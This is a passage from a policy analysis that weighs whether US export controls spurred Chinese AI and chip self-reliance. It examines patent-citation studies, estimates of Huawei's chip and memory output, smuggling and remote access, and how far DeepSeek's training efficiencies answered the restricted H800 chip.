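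Chinese companies became more open after 2022. Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models from one family in 2024, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Moonshot moved from a mix of open and closed models to a more open approach. The controls probably strengthened an existing preference, but the timing doesn't distinguish their effect from that of ChatGPT or competition among Chinese companies. A better test would be whether Chinese developers with plenty of chips keep their best models closed.

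### Chinese patents and American science

Restricting scientific exchange, like restricting chips, is a way to slow a rival, but it works only if Chinese inventors depend on American research. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, test this by linking 6.4 million Chinese patents to 38 million scientific papers through shared phrases. If a phrase in a patent had appeared in 100 earlier papers, 30 of them Chinese, China gets 30% of the credit for that phrase.

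| Share of the phrases in Chinese patents | 2000 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Credited to Chinese papers | 1% | 26% |
| Credited to American papers | 32% | 17% |
| New phrases that first appeared in Chinese papers | 7% | 46% |
| New phrases that first appeared in American papers | 21% | 12% |

New phrases are those that entered the scientific literature within ten years of the patent. China overtook the United States as their main source in 2017, and on the overall measure in 2021. Both changes came before the October 2022 chip rules, so those rules did not cause them.

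In 2025, patents on AI and semiconductors cited Chinese papers more often than American ones. American papers kept a small lead in patents on high-performance computing, quantum technology and biotechnology.

Under this method, a country that publishes more papers gets more credit, even if no inventor read them. China's publications grew greatly over the period, which could account for much of the rise in the first row of the table. The figures for new phrases are less affected because they credit only the country where a phrase first appeared. Among older phrases, which make up most of those in Chinese patents, 41% began in the United States and only 3% in China. The United States cannot withdraw ideas published decades ago, so China's dependence on them gives Washington little leverage.

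The measure is less suited to AI because Chen and Esposito include only papers in journals above a minimum citation rating, while AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. Independence from American papers also does not mean independence from American technology. For example, an engineer can design a chip using only Chinese science and still need a Dutch machine to make it.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, track the movement of technology through patents that American applicants filed in China. They estimate that filings fell by 12% to 40% in the affected fields after January 2018, when Washington imposed the first tariffs of the trade conflict. The 40% comes from reading a logarithmic coefficient as a percentage, and an exact conversion gives about 33%. Across all fields, filings fell by only about 5%.

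Yang and colleagues used an algorithm, rather than a list of restricted technologies, to choose which fields to count as affected. It sorted some 39,000 fields into three groups by how American filings had changed, and they treated the group with the steepest fall as the affected one. A large fall in that group is therefore partly a result of the method. In another group, American filings rose substantially. The affected fields included biomass energy and equipment for making electric vehicles, which are not obvious targets of American security policy.

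In the affected fields, Chinese applicants' filings in China rose by only 0.5% to 3.5%, so these data show no surge of replacement inventions. Because the data end in 2020, they can't show the effects of the chip rules.

### Who gains from a published method

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) partly tests whether scarce chips speed up the search for cheaper training methods, as Brookings believes, or slow it down, as Anthropic argues. Barnett listed 36 training methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the original researchers had needed to develop them. About half could have been developed with eight H100 chips, and a quarter took almost no computation.

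Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow a rival's progress on such methods. That weakens Anthropic's argument, but it doesn't show that scarcity speeds up progress. If a good idea needs only a few chips, an American laboratory can find it too. DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 methods Barnett counted for DeepSeek-V3, though he warns that developers tend to cite their own work.

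His estimates also leave out failed experiments and later full-scale tests, which may take far more compute than the first paper. Among the methods that needed significant computation, the compute required grew about 2.5-fold each year. If that growth continues, a chip shortage will matter more for research in 2028 than it did for the methods on his list.

Once researchers publish a method, anyone can use it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, show why this need not help the follower to catch up. Better efficiency lets a follower reach a given level of performance with less money, but it also lets the leader get more from its larger budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader has ten times the follower's compute and a new method doubles what each chip can do:

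| Who uses the method | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Follower only | 10 | 2 | 5 to 1 |
| Both | 20 | 2 | 10 to 1 |
| Leader only | 20 | 1 | 20 to 1 |

When Chinese laboratories publish their methods, the situation moves from the second row to the third. If American companies use those methods and keep their own methods secret, the ratio moves towards the last row. The leader therefore benefits when Chinese laboratories publish and American companies don't.

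There are exceptions. A method that works around the slow connections in a weakened chip is less useful to a company that can buy the full-strength version. Pilz and colleagues add that on some tasks, more compute barely helps beyond a certain point, so the follower can catch up.

Even when both sides benefit equally from shared methods, the lead measured in months can shrink. If everyone's effective compute grows tenfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute reaches the leader's present level in 12 months. If shared methods raise the growth to twentyfold, the follower gets there in about nine. The leader still has ten times as much effective compute, but about three months less to prepare before the follower can build what the leader has just built.

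## China's supply of AI chips under the controls

Published methods help both countries, so the ratio between them depends mainly on how many chips each can use. China makes some chips, buys some legally, smuggles some and rents some in data centres abroad. The provocation claim is mostly about the chips China makes.

### How an AI chip is made and where the controls apply

Export controls do little to stop Huawei from designing chips, but they limit what Chinese factories can make. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 by its specifications, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei plans to nearly match Nvidia's B200, a chip from late 2024, in late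 2028.

Lithography machines use light to print a chip's design onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. China cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet ones and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI thinks China's own advanced machines probably won't arrive until after 2030. That would keep SMIC at roughly the 5-nanometre generation until then, while TSMC plans to reach 1.6 nanometres by 2028. These numbers are names for generations of technology, and smaller ones mean denser chips. Anthropic wants Washington to close the remaining gaps in the controls on deep-ultraviolet machines and their maintenance.

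In fabrication, SMIC turns the printed patterns into working transistors. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its newest chips. SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work, is also lower. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that it was below 50% at 7 nanometres, against 90% at TSMC. Those reports date from July 2025 or earlier, and SMIC may have improved since.

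Yield also depends on the size of the die, a single piece of silicon, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip and calculates that the same defect rate would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. By the same formula, about 18% of dies would work at 665 square millimetres, roughly the size of those in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025. About 35% would work at 400 square millimetres, roughly the size of those in the newer 950. Huawei would therefore get about twice as much usable silicon from each wafer with the 950, but the 950 is less powerful on paper than the 910C.

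SMIC's capacity is hard to estimate. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million AI dies that year. But it expected only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because Huawei lacked memory. TSMC, in Taiwan, also made about three million dies for Huawei through a proxy company, in breach of the controls. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* estimates that these were equivalent to roughly a million H100s.

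Memory is the tightest constraint at present. An AI chip without stacks of HBM beside its logic dies sits idle waiting for data. CXMT, China's main memory maker, has started producing HBM3, which South Korean companies first shipped in 2022. Only a fifth of its output is usable, according to an article in Hindustan Times written after the remote-access rule of November 2026. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028.

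Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks in the last months of 2024, before the American ban on HBM took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Its estimate of the 1.5 million chips that Huawei will make this year shows how few of them depend on Chinese HBM:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
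| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch AI admits that its estimates of smuggled memory are speculative. It infers them partly from unexplained jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung products.

Packaging joins the logic dies and the memory into one device. China is stronger at this step because foreign chip companies have for decades paid Chinese firms to assemble their chips. The controls are also looser, covering some of the machines that make the vertical connections between stacked layers but not most of the machines that bond the layers together.

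### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Anthropic cites McGuire's estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. McGuire multiplied the number of chips each company might make by the processing power of each chip. These percentages come from his most generous case for Huawei, in which it makes 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. His middle case halves those chip numbers, and Huawei then produces under 3% as much as Nvidia in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Anthropic therefore quoted the figures less favourable to its argument.

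The generous estimate of China's AI chip output seems to have been right for 2025. In June of that year the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips, but Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei alone made 800,000. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*, the research firm IDC counted four million AI processors sold in China in 2025, and the Chinese broker Everbright Securities gives Huawei a fifth of the market, which would also be 800,000 chips.

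American officials appear to have underestimated Huawei's output by a factor of four, which is a reason to be cautious about current forecasts too. But analysts who took apart a Huawei 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, so the extra output doesn't show that Chinese factories had learned to replace foreign ones.

Estimates for 2026 and later differ mainly in which memory they let Huawei use and whom they compare it with:

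| Estimate | Assumption | Huawei's output as a share of the American output |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, generous case | 2 million chips in 2026, 4 million in 2027 | 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| McGuire, middle case | 1 million chips in 2026, 2 million in 2027 | Under 3% of Nvidia's in 2026, 1% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips in 2026, with memory from all sources | Under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 |
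| Epoch AI | Chinese HBM only | About 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026, 1% in 2028 |

The Institute for Progress had a lower estimate, expecting Huawei to make 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026, according to Hudson Institute's June 2026 testimony to Congress. The comparison covers all American production, including the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

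These estimates aren't fully independent, because they rely on the same company roadmaps and often on the same industry analysts. They also count peak arithmetic, usually in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same processing power. Huawei's chips probably fall further short in practice because its software is less mature. But a chip running a finished model often spends more time moving data than calculating. Epoch AI calculates that, measured by memory speed instead of arithmetic, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM will rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

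Nvidia disputes that China is a weak competitor. Its spokesperson told The Wire China that China's ability "to yield and scale competitive AI systems is a fact", and pointed to Chinese models that run well on Chinese hardware. Those models show that the chips work, but a model can run well on Huawei's chips even if Huawei makes very few of them.

If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Nvidia would produce roughly 200 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026, and Epoch AI expects this gap to shrink to 100 times by 2028. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte. By 2028, it would have 11 times as much HBM but get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. So as the Chinese memory maker CXMT improves, the limits on lithography and fabrication will matter more than the limit on memory.

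### The compute China does not make

Hindustan Times' figures for China's other sources also come from the Institute for Progress, which estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, gives the totals behind the remote-access share. China has the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s and rents about one million of them, or 22%. Smuggled chips, at a fifth of the total, would be equivalent to about 900,000 H100s, leaving a little over half to come from legal imports and Chinese-made chips.

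Other researchers get different shares, partly because they count different things:

- ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (November 2026) puts remote access at a fifth of China's compute but a third of the compute that is suitable for training the most advanced models. Rented chips usually sit in large clusters, which this training requires.
- The same newsletter had counted about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in all in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April. Its range was 1.8 million to 4.8 million, so the Institute for Progress's later total is within it.
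- Epoch AI estimated in April that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate was 660,000, or about a third of China's compute.
- CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that smuggled chips made up 10% of the training compute that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%.

Epoch AI's estimate that a third of China's AI computing power was smuggled and the Institute for Progress's estimate of a fifth can both be right. If the 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 were a third of the total, China had about two million. If the total then grew to 4.6 million and the smuggled part to 900,000, the smuggled share would fall to a fifth.

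All these figures are uncertain because smugglers hide what they do, but trade records give them some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons.

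Renting abroad has recently given Chinese companies about as much new compute as Huawei has. ChinaTalk counts about 700,000 H100-equivalents added between January and October 2026 at data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia whose tenants are probably Chinese. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output for the whole year at about 880,000. Chinese companies could therefore use American chips for much of 2026 without waiting for Huawei, so a Chinese chip industry that grew in response to the controls explains only part of how their models kept up. The November rule restricts renting in foreign data centres but not in American ones. Carnegie Endowment (2026) had warned in May that such a rule would push Chinese companies towards data centres in the United States.

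### A rising share of a restricted market

Other evidence suggests that China is replacing American chips quickly. Huawei held a fifth of the Chinese market in 2025, about double its share two years earlier. According to IDC, Chinese makers together sold 1.65 million processors that year, 41% of the market. UBS thinks domestic chipmakers could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028. The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push* reports a more cautious forecast from Morgan Stanley of 70% at the end of the decade. In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey from June 2026, Chinese technology executives said 30% of their spending on AI processors went to local chips, and they expected that share to be 46% over the following year.

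A market share measures Chinese sales against what Nvidia may sell in China, while McGuire and Epoch AI measure Chinese output against what Nvidia sells everywhere. The following invented numbers, in units of compute, show how the share can rise while the gap widens:

| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips sold in China | 4 | 9 |
| American chips sold in China | 6 | 1 |
| Chinese makers' share of the market | 40% | 90% |
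| Nvidia's output worldwide | 100 | 400 |
| Chinese output as a share of Nvidia's | 4% | about 2% |

In a hypothetical case, Chinese output more than doubles and China's chipmakers take over their home market, but Chinese buyers get no more new compute than before, while Nvidia's customers get four times as much. The real figures are similar. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028.

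Market shares also often count chips, not computing power. In 2026 Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia, but they add up to less than 4% of the compute. Sales within China also exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress expected American-designed chips to provide about 65% of all the compute available to China in 2027. A Chinese company could therefore have bought only Huawei chips at home and still done most of its training on Nvidia chips rented abroad.

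The rise in market share still matters, since buyers have begun to adapt their software to Chinese chips. But the UBS forecast is weak evidence on whether the United States is losing its advantage, because shutting Nvidia out would alone raise the Chinese share.

### Whether guaranteed demand builds a rival

The argument that the controls will eventually remove the American advantage depends on Huawei's customers helping it improve its software. Nvidia's software improved because leading AI companies pushed its chips to their limits and reported what went wrong. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind, and Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips even with Huawei's engineers on site. But Epoch AI also says CANN could improve as the controls push more Chinese work onto Ascend chips, which exposes faults that Huawei then fixes. DeepSeek is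 now moving its software to CANN, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

The critics' strongest example is memory. Huawei used Samsung's HBM for as long as it could get it. Now Huawei and other Chinese chip designers compete for everything CXMT can make, so CXMT has a good reason to expand production twentyfold in three years.

Huawei may also get around the lithography controls. It plans to stack one layer of logic on another, so that two layers made with SMIC's older process hold as many transistors as one layer made with a far more advanced process. Export controls mostly don't cover the machines that bond the layers, and Chinese companies seem to be buying them. The Dutch firm Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding machine, earned 45% of its revenue in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first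 half of the year. Huawei is trying the method in phone chips first and expects to use it in an Ascend chip in 2030. Nvidia will probably stack more advanced layers two years earlier.

Huawei's chips may also not need to match Nvidia's to be useful. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the better version of Huawei's Ascend 950 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory speed per dollar, and memory speed matters more than arithmetic for some uses of a finished model. Morgan Stanley's analysts say Chinese buyers who want to run models increasingly choose chips by the cost of using them, and Chinese makers are winning orders on price.

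The opposing argument is that American chips would add to China's supply without taking many orders from Huawei, and that refusing to sell them would do little to help Huawei. Huawei already sells nearly everything it can make, and the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* argues that Huawei's peak production will fall well short of Chinese demand. McGuire calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute in one year than it could make itself in a year until 2028 or 2029.

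This argument is convincing for the next two or three years, when factory capacity and memory supply limit Huawei more than demand does. It is weaker after that, because companies are deciding now whether to build the factories that will open in 2029, and they will build more if they expect Nvidia to stay out of China.

Controls on chipmaking tools matter more here than controls on chips. Without any of the controls, TSMC would still make Huawei's chips and Samsung would still sell it memory. Huawei would probably be a stronger designer than it is now, while SMIC and CXMT would be weaker. China as a whole would almost certainly have better chips for now, because Huawei's best chips of 2024 and 2025 used Taiwanese dies and Korean memory, but the longer-term effect is harder to judge.

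Switching to Chinese chips can also slow a company's work on its models. According to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), Chinese firms with too little compute must choose between improving their models now and making themselves less vulnerable to sanctions later. An engineer who spends six months moving software to CANN isn't improving a model, so China can become more independent while falling further behind.

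Some results in the coming years would favour the critics, and most of them can be compared with a forecast:

| Measure | Forecast | Result that would suggest China is catching up |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM, 2028 | About 1 million H100-equivalents, 1% of Nvidia's | More than 5% of Nvidia's, which is outside Epoch AI's range of uncertainty |
| HBM wafers that CXMT starts each month | 55,000 at the end of 2027, 100,000 at the end of 2028 | 100,000 by the end of 2027 |
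| SMIC's manufacturing process | No denser than the 5-nanometre generation until about 2030 | A denser process in mass production, or a working Chinese extreme-ultraviolet machine, by 2029 |
| First Ascend chip with stacked logic | 2030 | 2028 or 2029, in large numbers |

Yields deserve as much attention as wafer counts. If CXMT raised the usable share of its HBM from a fifth to a half, it would produce two and a half times as much usable HBM from the same number of wafers. SMIC would have to cut its defects per unit of area to about a third of the level in Epoch AI's example for half of its 800-square-millimetre dies to work.

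Even if China's chip production went very well, the American advantage would not end this decade. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, China starts two million memory wafers a month, more than the 1.4 million that some analysts forecast, and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei then makes 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents, which is 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. But that would be more than ten times Huawei's 2028 output from Chinese memory. If Huawei kept growing at close to that pace, the American advantage could disappear in the early 2030s.

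Meeting these targets would show that China had built a competitive industry, but not that the controls had caused it, because Beijing has funded chipmaking since 2014. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) offers the best chance of separating the effect of the controls from that of the funding. Chinese chip designers could buy HBM abroad until Washington banned its sale to them at the end of 2024. If the Chinese memory maker CXMT's investment in HBM rose much faster after the ban than its investment in ordinary memory, which Washington did not restrict in the same way, the ban would be the most likely reason. The worldwide demand for HBM that followed ChatGPT would still explain part of the difference.

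## DeepSeek as a case of efficiency under restriction

A shortage of chips matters less if engineers can get more out of each one. DeepSeek became the standard example in January 2025, when its R1 model shook stock markets. The company had built R1 on V3, which it said cost $5.6 million to train. DeepSeek publishes unusually detailed technical reports, so outsiders can examine whether the American rules gave it a reason to adopt each of its methods.

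| Release | Date | Parameters (billions) | Parameters used per token (billions) | Main novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | May 2024 | 236 | 21 | Compressed attention memory |
| V3 | December 2024 | 671 | 37 | Low-precision training, custom communication |
| R1 | January 2025 | As V3 | As V3 | Step-by-step reasoning |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | As V3 | As V3 | Comparing each token with only some earlier ones |
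| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 | 13 | Cheap handling of very long texts |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | The same, in a larger model |

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company first trained the base model on thousands of examples of step-by-step reasoning and then improved it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. R1 kept V3's size and design, so the argument about efficiency mostly concerns V3.

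### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the total training time at 2.788 million chip-hours. Pre-training, in which V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, took 2.664 million of those hours, or about 54 days with every chip running continuously. DeepSeek calculated a total cost of $5.576 million by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

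The company states that this sum covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. The sum also excludes salaries and the price of the hardware. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, and the cost table has no entry for developing that model.

One experiment gives an idea of how much the figure omits. Before training V3, DeepSeek trained a model about the size of V2 on about a trillion tokens to test a new way of doing the arithmetic, and compared the result with ordinary training. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the arithmetic as 155 billion operations per token for V2 and 250 billion for V3. If both test runs lasted a trillion tokens, the pair took about 8% as much arithmetic as V3's pre-training, so a dozen such experiments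 would have taken about as much as the pre-training itself.

Nobody outside DeepSeek has audited the reported chip-hours, but they are consistent with the model's design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas to V3 and predicts 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported figure. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million is lower than the reported cost, mainly because it assumes a lower price per chip-hour. The calculation takes DeepSeek's description of the model as given, so it would not reveal extra experiments or undisclosed chips.

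The fairest comparison is with another company's training run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million hours on H100s, a better chip. V3 performed about as well or better with an eleventh of the chip-hours, so the saving is real even with the omissions.

### How the main methods work

Most of V3's saving comes from a design called mixture of experts. In an ordinary model, every parameter is used for every token. Most of V3's layers instead contain 256 groups of parameters, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only eight of them. V3 therefore uses about 6% of its parameters on any one token. Training Llama 3.1 405B takes 2,448 billion operations per token, nearly ten times as many as training V3. If the two models were trained on similar amounts of text, this gap accounts for most of the elevenfold difference in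 chip-hours.

Compressed attention memory mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run. As a model generates text, it compares each new token with the earlier ones, and it stores data about every earlier token to avoid recalculating it. V3 stores a compressed version of this data and expands it when needed. This takes 70 kilobytes per token, against 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. A 100,000-token document therefore needs about 7 gigabytes instead of 52, on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

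Low-precision training does arithmetic with more coarsely rounded numbers. AI developers usually train with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of V3's heavy calculation. This halves the memory those numbers occupy and in theory doubles the speed. Rounding errors can ruin a training run, so DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small blocks, which kept an extreme value from affecting other blocks, and added up the results with 32 bits. In its tests, the model's error stayed within 0.25% of the error from ordinary training.

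V3 needed custom communication because it is far too big for one chip. Its experts are spread across many chips, which must constantly send each other data about tokens. Eight chips share a machine and exchange data over fast links, while a slower network connects the machines. DeepSeek found that moving the data took about as long as the calculations. Its engineers wrote a schedule that does both at once, so the chips rarely wait, and low-level code that reserves some of each chip's processing units for communication. They also changed the router so that the eight experts for any token sit on at most four machines. The token's data crosses the slow network once for each machine, and the fast links then carry it to the right chips.

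### Which methods answer the restricted chip

Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the October 2022 rules, which limited how fast exported chips could exchange data. To make it, Nvidia cut the speed of the H100's links between chips in the same machine from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. It also reduced a kind of high-precision arithmetic that AI training hardly uses, but the arithmetic V3 needed was as fast as before. If the slower links caused V3's efficiency, the savings should come from methods that reduce traffic between chips.

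| Method | What it saves | Does it answer the H800's slower links? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic | No, it adds traffic |
| Compressed attention memory | Memory | No |
| Low-precision training | Arithmetic time and memory | Slightly, since shorter numbers also travel faster |
| Guessing several tokens ahead | Time spent writing answers | No |
| Communicating while calculating | Waiting time | Partly |
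| At most four machines per token | Traffic between machines | Partly |
| Not splitting single calculations across chips | Traffic inside a machine | Yes |

Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, present the last three as adaptations to the H800. But two of them would also help a lab with H100s, because the bottleneck is mostly the network between machines, which Nvidia did not slow. Links inside an H800 machine are about four times as fast as that network. By the same arithmetic, links inside an H100 machine would be about nine times as fast, so sending a token between machines once and then passing it on inside would work even better there.

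The table contains no evidence that slower links made V3 cheaper. Mixture of experts cut the arithmetic roughly tenfold compared with Llama's design, but it required more communication, the one thing the H800 was short of. Without DeepSeek's communication methods, the chips would have wasted up to half their time. DeepSeek's engineers recovered that loss, but the H800 still made V3 harder to train, because a laboratory with H100s could have used all the same methods and spent less effort on moving data.

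Most of the ideas also have earlier origins. Google researchers published large mixture-of-experts models before the 2022 controls. Researchers at Meta developed the version of multi-token prediction that inspired DeepSeek's. Nvidia had already built support for 8-bit training into its chips, although Zhao and colleagues say no open model of this size had used it before V3. DeepSeek developed the compressed attention memory itself. Some American companies may have had similar methods, but they rarely publish such details.

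The controls could also have worked by limiting how many chips DeepSeek had. The sorting cannot test that, because every method in the table would help a laboratory with too few chips. Zhao and colleagues provide the best evidence that DeepSeek was short of chips. Its network design could connect 16,384, but "due to policy and regulatory constraints" the company installed just over 2,000. But a shortage of money gives engineers much the same reason to economise. The French start-up Mistral, which could buy any chip it could afford, released a mixture-of-experts model in December 2023, a year before V3.

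### Scarcity, trend or old stock

Brookings described the new training methods as a "direct result" of the American controls. This claim is strongest for compressed memory and 8-bit training at full scale, where DeepSeek seems to have gone further than others had in public. It is weak for mixture of experts, which did most to reduce training costs. Brookings also argued that easy access to computing power leaves engineers under less pressure to use it well. That is plausible, but it implies only that a laboratory with ample computing power will be slow to adopt cheaper methods, and such laboratories could copy DeepSeek's methods once they were published.

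In a January 2025 essay, Amodei explained V3's cost without referring to scarcity. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year, and he said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained nine to twelve months earlier, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The exact figure isn't public, but if it was $20 million to $40 million, the trend would put a similar model at $5 million to $10 million by the end of 2024, and V3's cost falls in that range.

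V3 was far ahead of the cost trend measured from Llama 3.1 405B. Meta released that model five months before V3, and a fourfold yearly fall in cost would have cut the chip-hours needed by a factor of about 1.8. The actual factor was 11. But Llama was easy to beat on efficiency because Meta had chosen a simple design that uses every parameter on every token. Measured from Claude, V3 was roughly on trend. That comparison matters more for the provocation claim, since the question is whether scarcity took DeepSeek past the best American practice.

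RAND's analysts pointed out that DeepSeek relied on Nvidia chips, some of which it had bought before export rules barred their sale to China. Nvidia could lawfully sell China the H800, a chip nearly as useful as the H100, until October 2023, so V3 shows what a good laboratory could do under the first version of the controls. DeepSeek was still using H800s to estimate the cost of its service in December 2025, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). It may also have had newer chips, which a Chinese company would have good reason not to mention. Tom's Hardware reports several investigations into whether DeepSeek obtained restricted Nvidia hardware through intermediaries in Singapore. If it did, its published figures overstate how much it achieved with limited hardware.

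Another possibility is that the controls limited the size of DeepSeek's models but not its skill. DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2 supports this. In it, the company attributes the model's narrower world knowledge, compared with leading closed models, to "fewer total training FLOPs" (less arithmetic during training) and says it plans to use more compute for pre-training. It also says that makers of open models have used too little compute in the later stages of training. A company that has fallen behind may prefer to blame its equipment, but these admissions are specific, and the plan to use more compute shows that DeepSeek did not think skill alone was enough.

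V3.2 also shows how scarcity can persist even when each token is cheap, because the model often needs more tokens to reach an answer. On a set of programming contest problems, it wrote about 42,000 tokens per problem, against 22,000 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. If a model costs half as much per token but writes twice as many, each answer costs the same.

Serving users also takes chips away from training. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek ran V3 and R1 on groups of 32 H800s that read users' text and groups of 144 that wrote the replies. One group of each kind uses 176 chips in total, about a twelfth as many as the cluster that trained V3.

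### V4 and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, having carried out its plan to use more compute. The arithmetic in pre-training grows roughly with the number of parameters used per token multiplied by the number of tokens. V4-Pro used 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which took about three times as much arithmetic as V3 had 16 months earlier. DeepSeek judged that V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by three to six months.

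*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also shows which of the older methods lasted. The company kept mixture of experts and multi-token prediction. It replaced its compressed attention with a version that compresses far more, so with a million-token text V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's arithmetic per new token and 10% of its memory. But it redesigned how it divides work among chips and dropped the limit on how many machines a token's experts can occupy. That limit had restricted which experts the router could choose, and DeepSeek removed it once it had a better solution, as one would expect of a workaround.

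Reports conflict on which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek said it used Huawei's Ascend processors, and Tom's Hardware that training on Ascend let it avoid the Nvidia supply chain altogether. Drawing on Reuters, The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* reports only that Huawei said its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, and that DeepSeek did not say whether it also used Nvidia chips. Quartz (2026) says it is unknown how the training was divided between the two companies' chips.

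The most credible account is that Huawei's chips did only part of the training for V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models. Huawei had every reason to claim as much of V4 as it could, and it claimed no more than that. By the same rough measure of arithmetic, all of V4-Flash's pre-training was about a fifth of the total for the two models, so the part Huawei described was smaller still. DeepSeek's technical report also describes the training calculations in terms specific to Nvidia chips, and the company compared its new code with versions written for Nvidia's software. A South China Morning Post article on the collaboration says that the most advanced Chinese models still depend on American chips for training. If Epoch AI is right that an earlier DeepSeek training run failed on Huawei's Ascend chips, even a share of V4-Flash's training is progress for Huawei.

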